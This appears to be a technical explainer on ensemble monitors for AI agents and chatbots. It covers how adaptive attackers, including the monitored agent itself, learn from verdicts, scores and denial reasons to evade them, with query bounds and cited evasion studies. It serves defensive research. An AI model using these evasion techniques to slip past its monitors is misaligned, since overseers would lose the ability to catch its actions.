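# Adaptive attackers who learn from the verdicts of an ensemble monitor

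## What is an ensemble monitor, and what can an attacker see of it?

A monitor judges an input, output or proposed action of an AI system and may flag it. It can be a language model that reads a conversation, a probe (a small classifier that works on the internal activations of the monitored model), or a simple rule that compares one field with another. An ensemble monitor consists of several monitors and a combination rule that turns their verdicts into one decision to allow or block. Companies use ensembles to keep chatbots from giving out dangerous information and to keep AI agents (models that act through software tools) from deleting files, leaking secrets or paying the wrong person.

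Evaluations of monitors usually report the share of attacks that the monitors catch. That share can be misleading when an attacker can try something, find out whether a monitor flagged it, and try again, because each verdict gives the attacker information as well as helping to protect the system. The attacker may be a person outside the system or the monitored agent itself. How long an ensemble can resist such an attacker depends on the quality of its members, what the attacker learns from each attempt, how many attempts it gets, and the consequences of failed attempts.

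### Three monitors and a payment

Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, studied a setting that we can use as a running example. A company's accounts-payable agent proposes to pay a supplier's invoice, and monitors check the proposal before any money moves. Suppose there are three monitors. All of them receive the user's request, the payment details and a short justification that the agent attaches. Each also receives one record that the others do not: the invoice e-mail, the company's vendor record, or the supplier's web portal. Each monitor compares the payee, account, amount and reference with its record, then approves or flags the proposal.

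The ensemble has three monitors so that each can check a different record. If a fraudster forges the invoice, the monitor that reads the invoice finds a match and approves, but the other two have a different account number in their records and flag the mismatch. If all three read the forged e-mail, they would be what Zanolini calls "one monitor counted three times", and all three would approve.

Developers also combine monitors because different kinds of detector make different mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the ensemble that the AI company Anthropic built to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers scored about 7,000 exchanges in which hired testers had tried to extract such help. Scores from a probe and a separate classifier model agreed less closely than scores from two classifier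 models, and the probe and classifier together let through fewer attacks than either alone. The researchers tuned the weights for combining the two scores on the test data, which slightly inflates the ensemble's measured performance, but equal weights did nearly as well.

The other reason to use an ensemble is to reduce computation. The probe reuses computations that the chatbot performs anyway, so it can check everything with almost no extra work. In the production version, it passes about 5.5% of traffic to the more compute-intensive classifier, and the whole system uses roughly a fortieth of the computation that an earlier single-classifier design did.

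### How several verdicts become one decision

Verdicts need a common form before any rule can combine them. In an experiment in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), one monitor returned "satisfied" or "violation", while another distinguished an unsafe destination from secret content. The software mapped both sets of verdicts to permit or reject. This mapping discards detail, so an attacker who receives only "reject" does not learn which problem caused it.

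Under the strictest combination rule, a flag from any of the three monitors blocks the payment. Under a majority vote, two flags block it. A developer who worries most about false alarms can require all three monitors to flag. If the monitors return scores instead of yes or no, the rule can average them and compare the result with a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and the monitors give a payment suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.4 and the payment passes. A rule that blocks when any single score is above 0.5 would have stopped it.

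The choice of rule affects both how many attacks get through and how many harmless payments are blocked. Assume that each of the three monitors misses 10% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless payments (a 1% false positive rate), and that their errors are independent. An attack gets past the any-flag rule only if all three monitors miss it, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. A harmless payment gets through only if none of the three flags it, which happens with probability 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97.03%, so the rule wrongly blocks about 2.97% of harmless payments. The same reasoning gives the other rows.

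| Combination rule | An attack passes if | Attacks missed | Harmless payments blocked | Blocked per 10,000 harmless payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | it misses | 10% | 1% | 100 |
| Any flag blocks | all three miss | 0.1% | 2.97% | 297 |
| Majority vote | at least two miss | 2.8% | 0.03% | 3 |
| All three must flag | at least one misses | 27.1% | 0.0001% | fewer than 1 |

Deployed systems show the same trade-off. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or denies the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fast first stage checks each action that reaches the classifier, and a slower second stage reconsiders only what the first has flagged, so the system blocks an action only if both stages flag it. The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary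 actions. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, on a sample of just 52.

The figures in the table are best cases in at least two respects. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) explain in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that multiplying miss rates is correct only when the monitors' errors are uncorrelated. If failures are correlated, meaning that monitors miss the same cases more often than independent errors would produce, more attacks get through than the table shows. False alarms can also exceed the estimate. When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards into one stack, it refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with the 60% suggested by measuring each safeguard separately.

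The arithmetic also assumes that nobody is trying to cause false alarms. Zanolini tested twelve monitors, one for each pairing of four small language models with the three records, against attackers who planted text to get correct payments blocked. In his pilot, almost no fraud passed under any of the main rules, but the any-flag rule blocked 98.5% of correct payments and a majority vote blocked 47.8%. A rule that required only approvals from monitors reading two different records blocked 0.4%. That comparison was exploratory, but in a follow-up on new payments, with the main comparisons fixed in advance, the two-record rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments and majority voting blocked 57.1%.

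### Knowledge, feedback and attempts

Security researchers commonly sort attackers into "white-box", with full knowledge of the system, and "black-box", with access only from outside. Each label combines several kinds of knowledge and access. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of research on inputs designed to fool classifiers, criticized papers for using "black box" inconsistently. It listed separately whether the attacker knows the algorithm, knows its learned parameters, can send test inputs, and sees only the final output class.

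For ensemble monitors, it helps to distinguish the attacker's prior knowledge, feedback and query budget. Prior knowledge is what the attacker knows before its first attempt about which monitors exist, what each one reads, the combination rule, and the weights and thresholds. *Blacklight* (2020), which proposed a defence for image classifiers, considered two levels of prior knowledge: "skilled" adversaries know that the defence is in place but not its settings, and "oracle" adversaries know everything about it except some randomly generated values. Feedback is whatever the attacker observes after an attempt. The query budget is the number of attempts the attacker can make. Flagged attempts are also counted separately, because they may have consequences that unflagged ones do not.

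These can come in any combination. A dishonest former employee might know every threshold in the payment system but have only one chance to exploit it, while a stranger who knows nothing about the monitors might be able to send invoices all year. Even a stranger who learns nothing from failure benefits from repeated attempts. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of passing, a thousand attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success.

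An attacker can also make up for limited knowledge of a monitor by making more attempts. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) treats black-box and white-box access as two ends of a spectrum, measured by the number of queries the attacker is allowed. With unlimited queries, the attacker knows the classifier's behaviour exactly. This assumes that the classifier stays the same. If an operator retrains a monitor or moves a threshold, some of what the attacker has learned becomes outdated.

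In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested defences for language models at three levels of access: complete access to the model's parameters and internal states, queries that return scores, and queries that return only the final output. They gave the attacker large computing resources because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take. That effort matters a great deal to the operator of an ensemble monitor, because limits on attempts may be part of the protection.

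### Levels of feedback

In the payment example, feedback can range from silence to a written explanation.

| Level of feedback | What a fraudster would observe after one attempt |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No sign of what happened to the payment |
| Delayed consequence | Days later, the money has arrived or it has not; or the company has closed the supplier account |
| Joint verdict | "Payment blocked" |
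| Member verdicts | The vendor-record monitor flagged; the other two approved |
| Scores | Suspicion of 0.93 from the vendor-record monitor, 0.48 from the portal monitor, 0.10 from the invoice monitor |
| Written reasons | "The account number differs from the vendor record" |

*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a study of what monitors should disclose when they reject an action, notes that an attacker who can see whether the action took effect already has the decision, even if the monitor emits no message. "Nothing" therefore describes only what attackers see when they cannot observe the outcome. A delayed consequence usually gives an attacker less information than an immediate verdict. If a fraudster sends twenty invoices in a month and the company then closes the account, the fraudster cannot tell which invoice prompted the closure.

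Seeing scores instead of verdicts helps an attacker most when the monitor nearly always gives the same verdict. In Zanolini's pilot, an attacker model searched for justifications that would get frauds approved, and saw only how often its target approved. The target approved nothing in 302 of 310 rounds, so the attacker had no way to tell a better attempt from a worse one. In the follow-up, he let the attacker see the probability that a monitor assigned to approving, which can change while the verdict stays the same. (One of the four models gave no probabilities, so the attacker used that model's stated checks of individual fields instead.) Even with this better feedback, no justification got its target to approve more than 8.3% of the frauds used in the search.

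A written reason can reveal more or less than a score, depending on what it contains. A stock phrase reveals nothing beyond the joint verdict, but an attacker who reads which check failed learns which condition to meet next time. The agent may need the same information to finish a legitimate task, as Man and colleagues illustrate with a rent payment. A landlord's notice announces a genuine increase of 100 euros, and an attacker has added a line that redirects the money. If the monitor returns only a message that the request cannot be completed, the agent gives up on the legitimate increase as well. If the message states which rule the payment broke, both the agent and the attacker can use it to correct the payment.

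They also measured the effect, using one pairing of agent and monitor against an attacker that could read every message and had five attempts per scenario. Replacing a fixed refusal with written reasons raised the attack success rate, the share of attack goals achieved within the stated budget, from 30.3% to 39.3%. The share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed under attack changed little, from 58.6% to 60.1%. What the attacker read may not explain the whole rise, because success also rose, from 1.2% to 2.7%, on a second benchmark whose fixed attacks do not respond to messages. One possible explanation is that asking a model to justify its decisions changes some of them.

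Developers still have good grounds for telling an agent why its action was denied. When Claude Code's auto mode denies an action, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer route, so a false alarm leads to one retry instead of ending the session. Anthropic limits this feedback by stopping the agent after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. The system then turns to a human, or ends the process if none is available. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the same limits for the version that became standard on most of its non-enterprise plans in August 2026.

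### Who the attacker is

The most familiar attacker is an outside user who wants the system to do something its developer forbids. Researchers call a successful attempt a jailbreak. The user gets immediate feedback from the system's reply and can try as many times as the service allows.

In a prompt injection, by contrast, a third party plants text in data that the system reads, such as a web page or an invoice, and the user is the victim. This attacker may see very little. For example, someone who has tampered with an invoice normally learns the result from a bank balance. Man and colleagues assume an attacker with much more access, who reads the agent's whole public record and can rewrite messages on their way to the agent. This is a demanding test but probably not a typical case. The third party's text also often reaches only some of the monitors. In the payment example, text in the invoice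 reaches one monitor, while the agent's justification reaches all three.

That makes the monitored agent a well-placed attacker. It writes the justification, proposes the action and, in a system like auto mode, receives the reason for each denial. According to Anthropic's account of auto mode, an agent can take a dangerous action because it is overeager, makes an honest mistake, has been hijacked by planted text, or has goals of its own. The company wrote that it did not see agents with goals of their own in practice. But a well-meaning agent that keeps retrying a blocked task is also searching for a version that passes, and the feedback helps it just as much.

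Finally, the pressure may come from training. If developers penalise a model during training whenever a monitor flags its behaviour, each update makes unflagged behaviour more likely. The model may stop misbehaving, or it may drift, without anyone intending it, into forms of misbehaviour that the monitor misses. Each training episode is an attempt, the reward is the feedback, and there can be far more attempts than any outside user could make. Nasr and colleagues used a similar mechanism deliberately when they trained an attacking model on score feedback from the defences it faced.

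### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A static test evaluates a monitor on fixed attacks that do not adapt to it. Anthropic commissioned one such test of auto mode from Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm. The testers ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, with attacks they had optimised against an earlier Claude model. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three newer Claude models with auto mode on. But without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the monitor had almost nothing to stop.

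An adaptive attacker changes its attempts based on what it knows or observes about the monitor. The literature also uses "adaptive" in two narrower senses that are easy to confuse. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) uses it for an attacker who can query the target and learn from the answers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses it for an attack built after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how the defence works, so the attacker need not receive any feedback.

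Zanolini's results show how much damage an attacker can do with prior knowledge alone. For each combination rule, he picked the attack condition, out of the 84 in his follow-up study, that did the most damage on half of the payments. He then tested it on the other half without further adjustment. His best weighted vote blocked 60% of correct payments under the attack chosen for it, compared with 7.4% across attacks not used to set the rules. Majority voting blocked 100%, compared with 57.1%, and the two-record rule blocked 10%, compared with 0.9%. None of the chosen attacks got a fraudulent payment approved.

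## How much does each verdict tell an attacker?

The most damaging attacks in Zanolini's study relied on prior knowledge of each combination rule rather than feedback. An attacker who starts with less knowledge has to learn from the verdicts. Information theory, the mathematics of storing and transmitting messages, provides a way to measure how much an attacker learns from one verdict and calculate the fewest attempts that could be enough.

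### Measuring feedback in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose a payment passes only if it goes to the right account, and the attacker has eight equally likely candidates. The attacker can find the right account with three yes/no questions that each halve the list, so they need 3 bits of information.

When outcomes are not equally likely, the rarer ones carry more information. An outcome with probability p carries log2(1/p) bits. The average over all the outcomes is the entropy, written H:

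H = the sum, over all outcomes, of p × log2(1/p)

For a yes/no answer, this becomes h(p) = p × log2(1/p) + (1 − p) × log2(1/(1 − p)), which reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is one half.

A joint verdict therefore carries at most 1 bit, and against a good ensemble it usually carries much less. If the ensemble flags 99 of every 100 attempts, a pass carries 6.64 bits, while a flag carries only 0.0145 bits because the attacker expected it. The average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits. In Zanolini's pilot, where the target almost never approved anything, learning whether a round had produced any approval provided about 0.17 bits.

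Entropy measures how unpredictable the feedback is. The attacker wants to know something more specific, namely what will pass. Call this unknown T and the feedback Z. The mutual information between them is the average amount by which seeing Z reduces the uncertainty about T:

I(Z;T) = H(T) − H(T|Z)

Here H(T|Z) is the average uncertainty about T that remains once the attacker has seen Z. The leakage of one piece of feedback is the reduction in uncertainty, H(T) − H(T|Z). It can be smaller than the entropy of the feedback, but never larger. Suppose a monitor would flag half of the attacker's candidates, but gives the wrong verdict at random 10% of the time. Its verdicts still have an entropy of 1 bit, but h(0.1) = 0.47 bits of that are noise, leaving 0.53 bits about the candidate.

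More detailed feedback can give an attacker more information. The verdicts of five monitors can form 2^5 = 32 patterns, so they carry at most log2(32) = 5 bits. A score with 100 levels carries at most log2(100), or about 6.6 bits. Real feedback often carries far less. If each of the five monitors flags 99 of every 100 attempts, their verdicts together carry at most 0.40 bits, and if all five always agree, they carry only 0.08 bits, the same as one monitor. A score may also vary with an invoice's length or wording for reasons unrelated to whether the invoice will pass, and that part of the 6.6 bits does not help the attacker.

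### One passing candidate in a million

The number of attempts an attack needs depends on how much each verdict reveals, as well as on how many bits the attacker lacks. Suppose a payment passes only if it carries the right six-digit code, and the attacker knows nothing about the code. There are a million possible codes, so the attacker lacks log2(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits. With joint verdicts, each failed attempt rules out only one code. The first verdict gives the attacker about 0.00002 bits, and finding the code takes about 500,000 attempts on average.

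Now suppose the ensemble flags any payment above a secret limit, which could be any amount up to 10,000 euros, to the cent. There are again a million possibilities, but an attempt at 5,000 euros rules out half of them whatever the verdict. The next attempt can rule out half of the rest, and 20 verdicts are enough to find the limit. The attacker starts with the same uncertainty and gets the same kind of feedback as before, but this search is about 25,000 times shorter because each verdict can halve the remaining candidates.

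No strategy can reliably find one candidate in a million with fewer than 20 yes/no verdicts. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke proved a general result of this kind in 2020. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows how the developer trained the classifier, but does not know the training data. The proof represents the attacker's plan as a tree. Each fork is an attempt, with one branch for each verdict, and each endpoint is the attack that the attacker finally launches. A plan with N attempts has at most 2^N endpoints. If no single attack would succeed against more than one in a million of the classifiers that the attacker might be facing, then 2^N endpoints cover at most 2^N in a million of them. This gives

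N ≥ log2(desired chance of success ÷ best chance of success without feedback)

An attacker needs at least 20 attempts for near-certain success and at least 19 for a 50% chance, so accepting much worse odds lowers the minimum by only one attempt.

The same counting works for richer feedback, if we replace 2 with the number of answers that the attacker might receive.

| Feedback | Possible answers | Most that one answer can carry | Fewest answers that could identify one candidate in a million |
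|---|---|---|---|
| Joint verdict | 2 | 1 bit | 20 |
| Member verdicts from five monitors | 32 | 5 bits | 4 |
| Score with 100 levels | 100 | 6.6 bits | 3 |

An attacker reaches these minimums only if every attempt splits the remaining candidates evenly among the possible verdicts, which is rarely possible in real attacks. A monitor judges one attempt at a time, and its verdict rules out other candidates only to the extent that the monitor treats similar attempts alike. The search is short when it treats them very much alike, as with the payment limit, but when each case is separate, as with the code, the attacker has to test the candidates one by one.

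Głuch and Urbanke illustrate both extremes with two classifiers that learn the same simple task, telling apart points on two parallel lines. If the classifier draws one straight boundary between the lines, they expect that an attacker can recover it with two binary searches, however large the training set. If the classifier instead gives each point the label of the nearest training example, its boundary depends on where individual examples happen to fall. They proved that the number of queries an attacker needs then grows at least in proportion to the size of the training set. Their rule of thumb is that a less predictable boundary is safer against an attacker with limited queries. The proof concerns a two-dimensional toy problem, but the contrast carries over to monitors. A rule with a numerical threshold is close to the first case, while a language model that reads a payment's justification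 is probably between the two.

Real attacks also differ from the example in ways that make them easier. Usually more than one candidate passes, which shortens even a blind search. Most attackers also start with some idea of what might work, so they can narrow the search before they see any verdicts.

### A proposed formula for language models

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tried to turn leakage into a general prediction for attacks on language models. They claim that an attacker who accepts a probability of failure ε needs at least

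N ≥ log2(1/ε) ÷ I

queries, where I is the leakage per query. If this were right, an operator could decide how much to reveal, look up the number of queries that an attack would need, and set a rate limit below it.

The researchers tested the formula on seven language models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three versions of OLMo 2 and two of Llama 4. The attacker tried to extract the developer's hidden instructions, to obtain harmful answers, or to recover text that the researchers had made the model forget. At the four levels of disclosure, the attacker saw the model's answer alone, the answer with the model's written reasoning, the answer with numerical scores for the words in it, or all three. Each attack could use up to 2,000 queries.

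Attackers who saw only the model's answer needed about a thousand queries, those who also saw the scores needed about a hundred, and those who saw the full reasoning needed a few dozen. The researchers plotted the number of queries against their estimate of the leakage, both on logarithmic scales, so a slope of −1 means that doubling the leakage halves the number of queries. The average slopes for the seven models were between −1.03 and −0.97 for attacks that adapted to the model's responses, and between −0.32 and 0.26 for attacks that only paraphrased a starting request without using the feedback.

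However, the formula itself is wrong as a minimum. Suppose the attacker wants to learn one yes/no fact, both answers are equally likely, and a single query reveals the answer. That query leaks 1 bit and leaves the attacker certain, but for a failure probability of 1%, the formula gives a minimum of log2(100) ÷ 1, or about 6.6 queries. This minimum grows without limit as the acceptable failure probability approaches zero, even though one query is still enough.

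The formula still fails when the answers are noisy. If each answer is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, it leaks 0.53 bits, and the formula gives a minimum of 13 queries. But an attacker who takes the majority of five answers is wrong only 0.9% of the time.

The mistake lies in how the proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates errors to information. Fano's inequality limits how much uncertainty can remain for someone who is rarely wrong. Kaneko and Baldwin correctly start from this limit, but then treat it as the amount that the attacker must have learned. A sound version runs as follows. Suppose that T has K possible values and that the attacker names the wrong one with probability ε. The remaining uncertainty has two parts. One is whether the attacker is wrong, which is worth h(ε) bits. The other is which of the K − 1 other values is correct when the attacker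 is wrong, which is worth at most ε × log2(K − 1) bits on average. The answers have to supply everything else:

N × C ≥ H(T) − h(ε) − ε × log2(K − 1)

C is the most information that any one answer can give at any point in the search. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) gives a slightly weaker form for K equally likely values, in which the failure probability is at least 1 − (bits of information gained + 1) ÷ log2(K). Kaneko and Baldwin derive the same form later in their paper, for unknowns with many possible values. They then simplify it to log2(1/ε) ÷ I, but for a failure probability of 1%, this step is valid only if there are more than about 210 equally likely values.

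The table compares the two minimums with the number of answers that is enough for a 99% chance of success.

| What the attacker wants to learn | Leakage per answer | Kaneko and Baldwin's minimum | Fano-type minimum | Number that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A yes/no fact, from exact answers | 1 bit | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| A yes/no fact, from answers that are right 90% of the time | 0.53 bits | 13 | 2 | 5 |
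| One candidate in a million, from answers that halve the field | 1 bit | 7 | 20 | 20 |
| One candidate in a million, testing each in turn | 0.00002 bits at first, 1 bit when two remain | about 311,000 | 20 | 990,000 |

In the top two rows, the claimed minimum is wrong, because a smaller number is enough. In the third row, it is correct but too weak, because it depends only on the acceptable failure probability and not on how much the attacker has to find out. For example, if the hidden text has 1,000 bits of uncertainty, the answers must carry at least 989 bits in total, but the claimed minimum is only 6.6.

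The last row shows that the Fano-type bound, though always valid, can be extremely loose, because C has to cover the most informative answer in the whole search. Kaneko and Baldwin's definition of leakage avoids this looseness by measuring the information before the search begins. That is unsafe in general, because an attempt that reveals almost nothing at the start may reveal a great deal once earlier answers have narrowed the possibilities.

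### What the experiments still support

The measured query counts do not depend on the theorem, and they are good evidence that attackers who use feedback benefit from richer feedback, at least on these models and tasks. The consistent slope of −1 is also a real pattern in the data. On one task, DeepSeek-R1's slope differed from −1 (p = 0.039), although the text describes all seven models as consistent with −1. With 21 combinations of model and task, chance alone would produce about one such result.

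The paper also reports that no adaptive attack it tested needed fewer queries than its formula allows. The formula is not a true minimum, so better attacks could need fewer.

The leakage estimates are also open to doubt. The researchers trained a language model to estimate the mutual information, using three methods that each give a lower bound, and took the highest of the three. They call this conservative. *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, where both researchers work, repeats that description but acknowledges that the estimates are approximate. Underestimating leakage is unsafe for a defender, because an attacker may then need fewer queries than the operator expects.

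It is also unclear what the estimates measure. The researchers estimated how much information the visible output gives about a label for whether the attack succeeded. For harmful answers, the label came from a moderation tool that judged the model's reply. If the label refers to the same reply that the attacker sees, the text of that reply already determines the label, and word scores cannot add any real information about it. The measured increase would then come from the estimator, which may do better with more inputs. In any case, the label covers only whether one attempt succeeded, and an attacker facing a monitor needs to learn which later attempt will succeed.

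The comparison between adaptive and non-adaptive attacks has a similar weakness. An attacker who ignores word scores gains nothing from them, so the design partly accounts for the flat slopes. The attacks also differed in ways other than their use of feedback. One of the two adaptive methods normally relies on access to the model's parameters, which none of the four disclosure levels provides.

The article is right that if an operator allows N queries an hour and each leaks at most I bits, the attacker gains at most N × I bits an hour. This follows from the sound bound, as long as I is the most that any answer can carry at any stage. But the figures of a thousand, a hundred and a few dozen queries should not be applied to monitors, because even the lowest level of disclosure in these experiments included the model's full answer, which can reveal far more than a message that a payment has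 been blocked.

### Whether richer feedback helps in practice

*JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer parallel to a monitor's score. It tested attacks on seven decision models, which choose one answer from a fixed list and return a probability for every option. Companies use such models to route complaints, classify contract clauses or decide whether a password found in computer code is real. Two of the 16 tasks resembled monitoring. One was to decide whether a message was an attack, and the other was to decide whether a comment was toxic.

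The attacker could add text to one field of each record and see the model's chosen answer and the probabilities. For each of 990 combinations of a record and a wrong answer, it had up to 256 queries to make the model choose that answer. Among records the model had originally answered correctly, the attack succeeded 31.6% to 99.4% of the time, depending on the model. The median successful attack took between 17 and 72 queries. Nine fixed attacks, which used one query each, succeeded between 6.3% and 33.1% of the time on average. The search guided by probabilities succeeded 3.0 to 8.0 times as often as the average fixed attack.

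That ratio overstates what the probabilities contributed. It compares the search with the average of nine fixed attacks, several of which were weak. On OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, the search succeeded 88.2% of the time and the average fixed attack 20.9%, but one fixed attack reached 68.2%, so the search was only 1.3 times as successful as that attack. The search also had more queries and tailored its text to each record. Birur and colleagues acknowledge that separating these effects would require a search with the same budget that sees only the chosen answer, which they did not run.

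They do offer some indirect evidence that probabilities guide the search. In some cases the model gave the attacker's chosen answer a probability below 1% and another answer at least 99%, so the probabilities initially gave the search little visible signal. Attacks succeeded in 26% of these cases on one model, compared with 62% when the signal was visible. On two other models the success rate fell from 60% to 11% and from 70% to 47%. On gpt-6-luna it hardly changed, at 88% and 89%. However, the cases without a visible signal are also those in which the model was most certain of the right answer, and they may be harder to attack whatever feedback the attacker receives.

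The researchers also attacked gpt-6-luna through an ordinary chat interface that returns no probabilities. The attacker asked for each answer nine times and used the frequencies instead. The attack success rate fell from 88.2% to 76.5%, and the cost of each success rose about sevenfold, from $0.0067 to at least $0.0478. The missing probabilities may not explain the whole difference, because the two interfaces also differ in their instructions and in how they present the options. Still, the result shows that withholding a score does not fully hide it. If a monitor's verdicts vary at random from one run to the next, an attacker can estimate the probability behind them by repeating an attempt.

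*What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) had better control over feedback and found almost no benefit from additional detail. It studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a saboteur trains a model to show when the input contains a particular pattern. A defender who suspects a backdoor searches for a pattern that triggers it. This search resembles an attacker's, since both involve trying an input, observing the response, and looking for an input that produces the desired result.

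The researchers ran the same search procedure on image classifiers with two kinds of feedback. Binary feedback showed only whether the classifier had returned the saboteur's chosen label, while label feedback showed which of ten labels it had returned. The table gives the share of searches that found a working pattern, for the two types of backdoor on which any search succeeded.

| Query budget | Easier backdoor, binary | Easier backdoor, label | Harder backdoor, binary | Harder backdoor, label |
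|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 10.8% | 10.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 8,192 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 32,768 | 86.7% | 89.2% | 8.3% | 7.5% |

Each figure comes from 120 searches, so the largest difference is three searches. On a third type of backdoor, no search succeeded with either kind of feedback. The researchers had developed the search procedure on the same classifiers, and they present the results as a description of that procedure, not as a general test.

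Differences between the tasks help explain why the two studies point in different directions. *JevBreak* compared an extended search with a single attempt, while Hwang and Seok held the search and the budget fixed and changed only the feedback. The additional information also differed in kind. A probability can rise gradually before the chosen answer changes, so the attacker can tell whether an attempt brought them closer. They may learn little from the name of a wrong label about how close an image is to receiving the right one.

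The searcher with binary feedback also had something like a score already. The procedure tested each candidate pattern on 96 images and ranked it by the share of 64 of them that received the saboteur's label. Averaging 64 yes/no answers gives a scale with 65 levels. Using 96 queries per candidate made the list of candidates much shorter, since a budget of 32,768 queries covers only 341 of them.

Hwang and Seok also proved that label feedback can greatly reduce the number of queries when the searcher makes the best use of it. They constructed two families of 48 possible classifiers, each with its own working pattern. With label feedback, guaranteed success takes 5 queries in one family and 15 in the other. With binary feedback, it takes 47 in both. The information in a first query doesn't explain the difference between 5 and 15. For every query, both families return each label equally often,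 so a first query carries the same information in either family, at most about 2 bits. Identifying one classifier among 48 takes 5.6 bits, which at 2 bits per query would suggest about three queries for both families.

The gap arises because each label in the faster family splits the remaining possibilities in a new way, while an unlucky searcher in the slower family eliminates them one at a time. The number of queries grows logarithmically with family size in the faster family and linearly in the slower one. The researchers also trained image classifiers to behave like both families, and all 6,048 responses they checked matched the design.

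How long an attack takes depends on how much each verdict adds to what the attacker learned from earlier ones, so an operator can't predict it from the leakage of a single verdict, even after measuring that leakage perfectly. In an ensemble, the amount each verdict adds depends partly on whether the attacker can use the verdicts of individual monitors to work on one monitor at a time.

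## Does adding monitors make an attack need more queries?

Adding a monitor can multiply the number of attempts an attack needs, increase it by a fixed amount, or leave it unchanged. A simple model of the search gives a figure for each case and shows what it depends on.

### A search against three monitors

Suppose an ensemble has three monitors and blocks an attempt if any of them flags it. Call an attempt a candidate if it would achieve the attacker's goal once it got through. Each monitor passes 1% of the attacker's candidates, and the monitors' verdicts are independent. The attacker draws candidates at random until one passes all three monitors.

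The chance that a candidate passes all three monitors is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, so with joint verdicts the search takes a million attempts on average. (Finding the six-digit code took half as many because each failure ruled out one code from a fixed list.)

Attackers who see each monitor's verdict may be able to satisfy the three monitors one at a time. They need about 100 attempts to satisfy the first, then keep whatever worked and need about 100 more for each of the other two, or about 300 in total. Attackers who can work on all three in the same attempt need only about 183, the average length of the slowest of three parallel searches.

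If the monitors all pass the same candidates, the search takes about 100 attempts, whatever feedback the attacker receives.

| Monitors | Independent, joint verdicts | Independent, satisfied one at a time using member verdicts | All pass the same candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 200 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 300 | 100 |
| 4 | 100,000,000 | 400 | 100 |

Three member verdicts give the attacker far more information per attempt than a joint verdict (about 0.24 bits against 0.00002 at the start), but they shorten the search only if the attacker can get past one monitor without making the others flag the attempt. Suppose that after a change aimed at a new monitor, each monitor already passed still passes the attempt with probability k, and that the attacker undoes any change that makes one of them flag it. Getting past the first, second and third monitors then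 takes 100, 100/k and 100/k² attempts. The total is 300 if k is 1, 700 if k is 0.5, and 11,100 if k is 0.1. If k is 0.01, each change is equivalent to a new random attempt, and the total is back to about a million.

The payment system contains both extremes. Changing the invoice cannot affect the verdicts of monitors that do not read it. But all three monitors read the agent's justification, so a change there that stops one from flagging the payment may cause another to flag it.

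The figure of a million applies only if the attacker cannot test the monitors separately. If the attacker has a harmless payment that all three monitors approve, and it alters only the part that one monitor reads, any block must come from that monitor. The attacker then learns as much from the joint verdict as it would from that monitor's own verdict, and the search may take only 300 attempts. Hiding the individual verdicts therefore protects an ensemble best when its monitors read the same material, but such monitors are also more likely to miss the same cases.

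A more lenient combination rule also shortens the search. Under a majority vote, a candidate needs to get past only two of the three monitors, which happens 0.0298% of the time. Blind search with joint verdicts then takes about 3,400 attempts instead of a million.

In *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), an attacker who could see which component of a safeguard pipeline had blocked each request succeeded on 71% of a set of clearly harmful requests. The best standard attack succeeded on 0%, and an attack prepared with no access to the pipeline succeeded on 33%.

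### When monitors miss the same cases

Most real ensembles fall somewhere between independence and perfect agreement. For two monitors, the correlation coefficient ρ measures where. If one monitor misses a share p1 of attacks and the other a share p2, then

joint miss rate = p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

To see why, give each monitor a 1 when it misses an attack and a 0 when it catches one. The product of the two numbers is 1 only when both monitors miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. The covariance is ρ times the two standard deviations, and each standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is that monitor's miss rate.

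If both monitors miss 10% of attacks, each standard deviation is 0.3 and the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. That is 1% when ρ is 0 and 5.5% when ρ is 0.5. The table also shows the same calculation for monitors that each miss 1%, and the average length of a blind search.

| ρ | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Attempts needed | Both miss, if each misses 1% | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
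| 0 | 1% | 100 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 53 | 0.109% | 917 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 18 | 0.505% | 198 |
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 1% | 100 |

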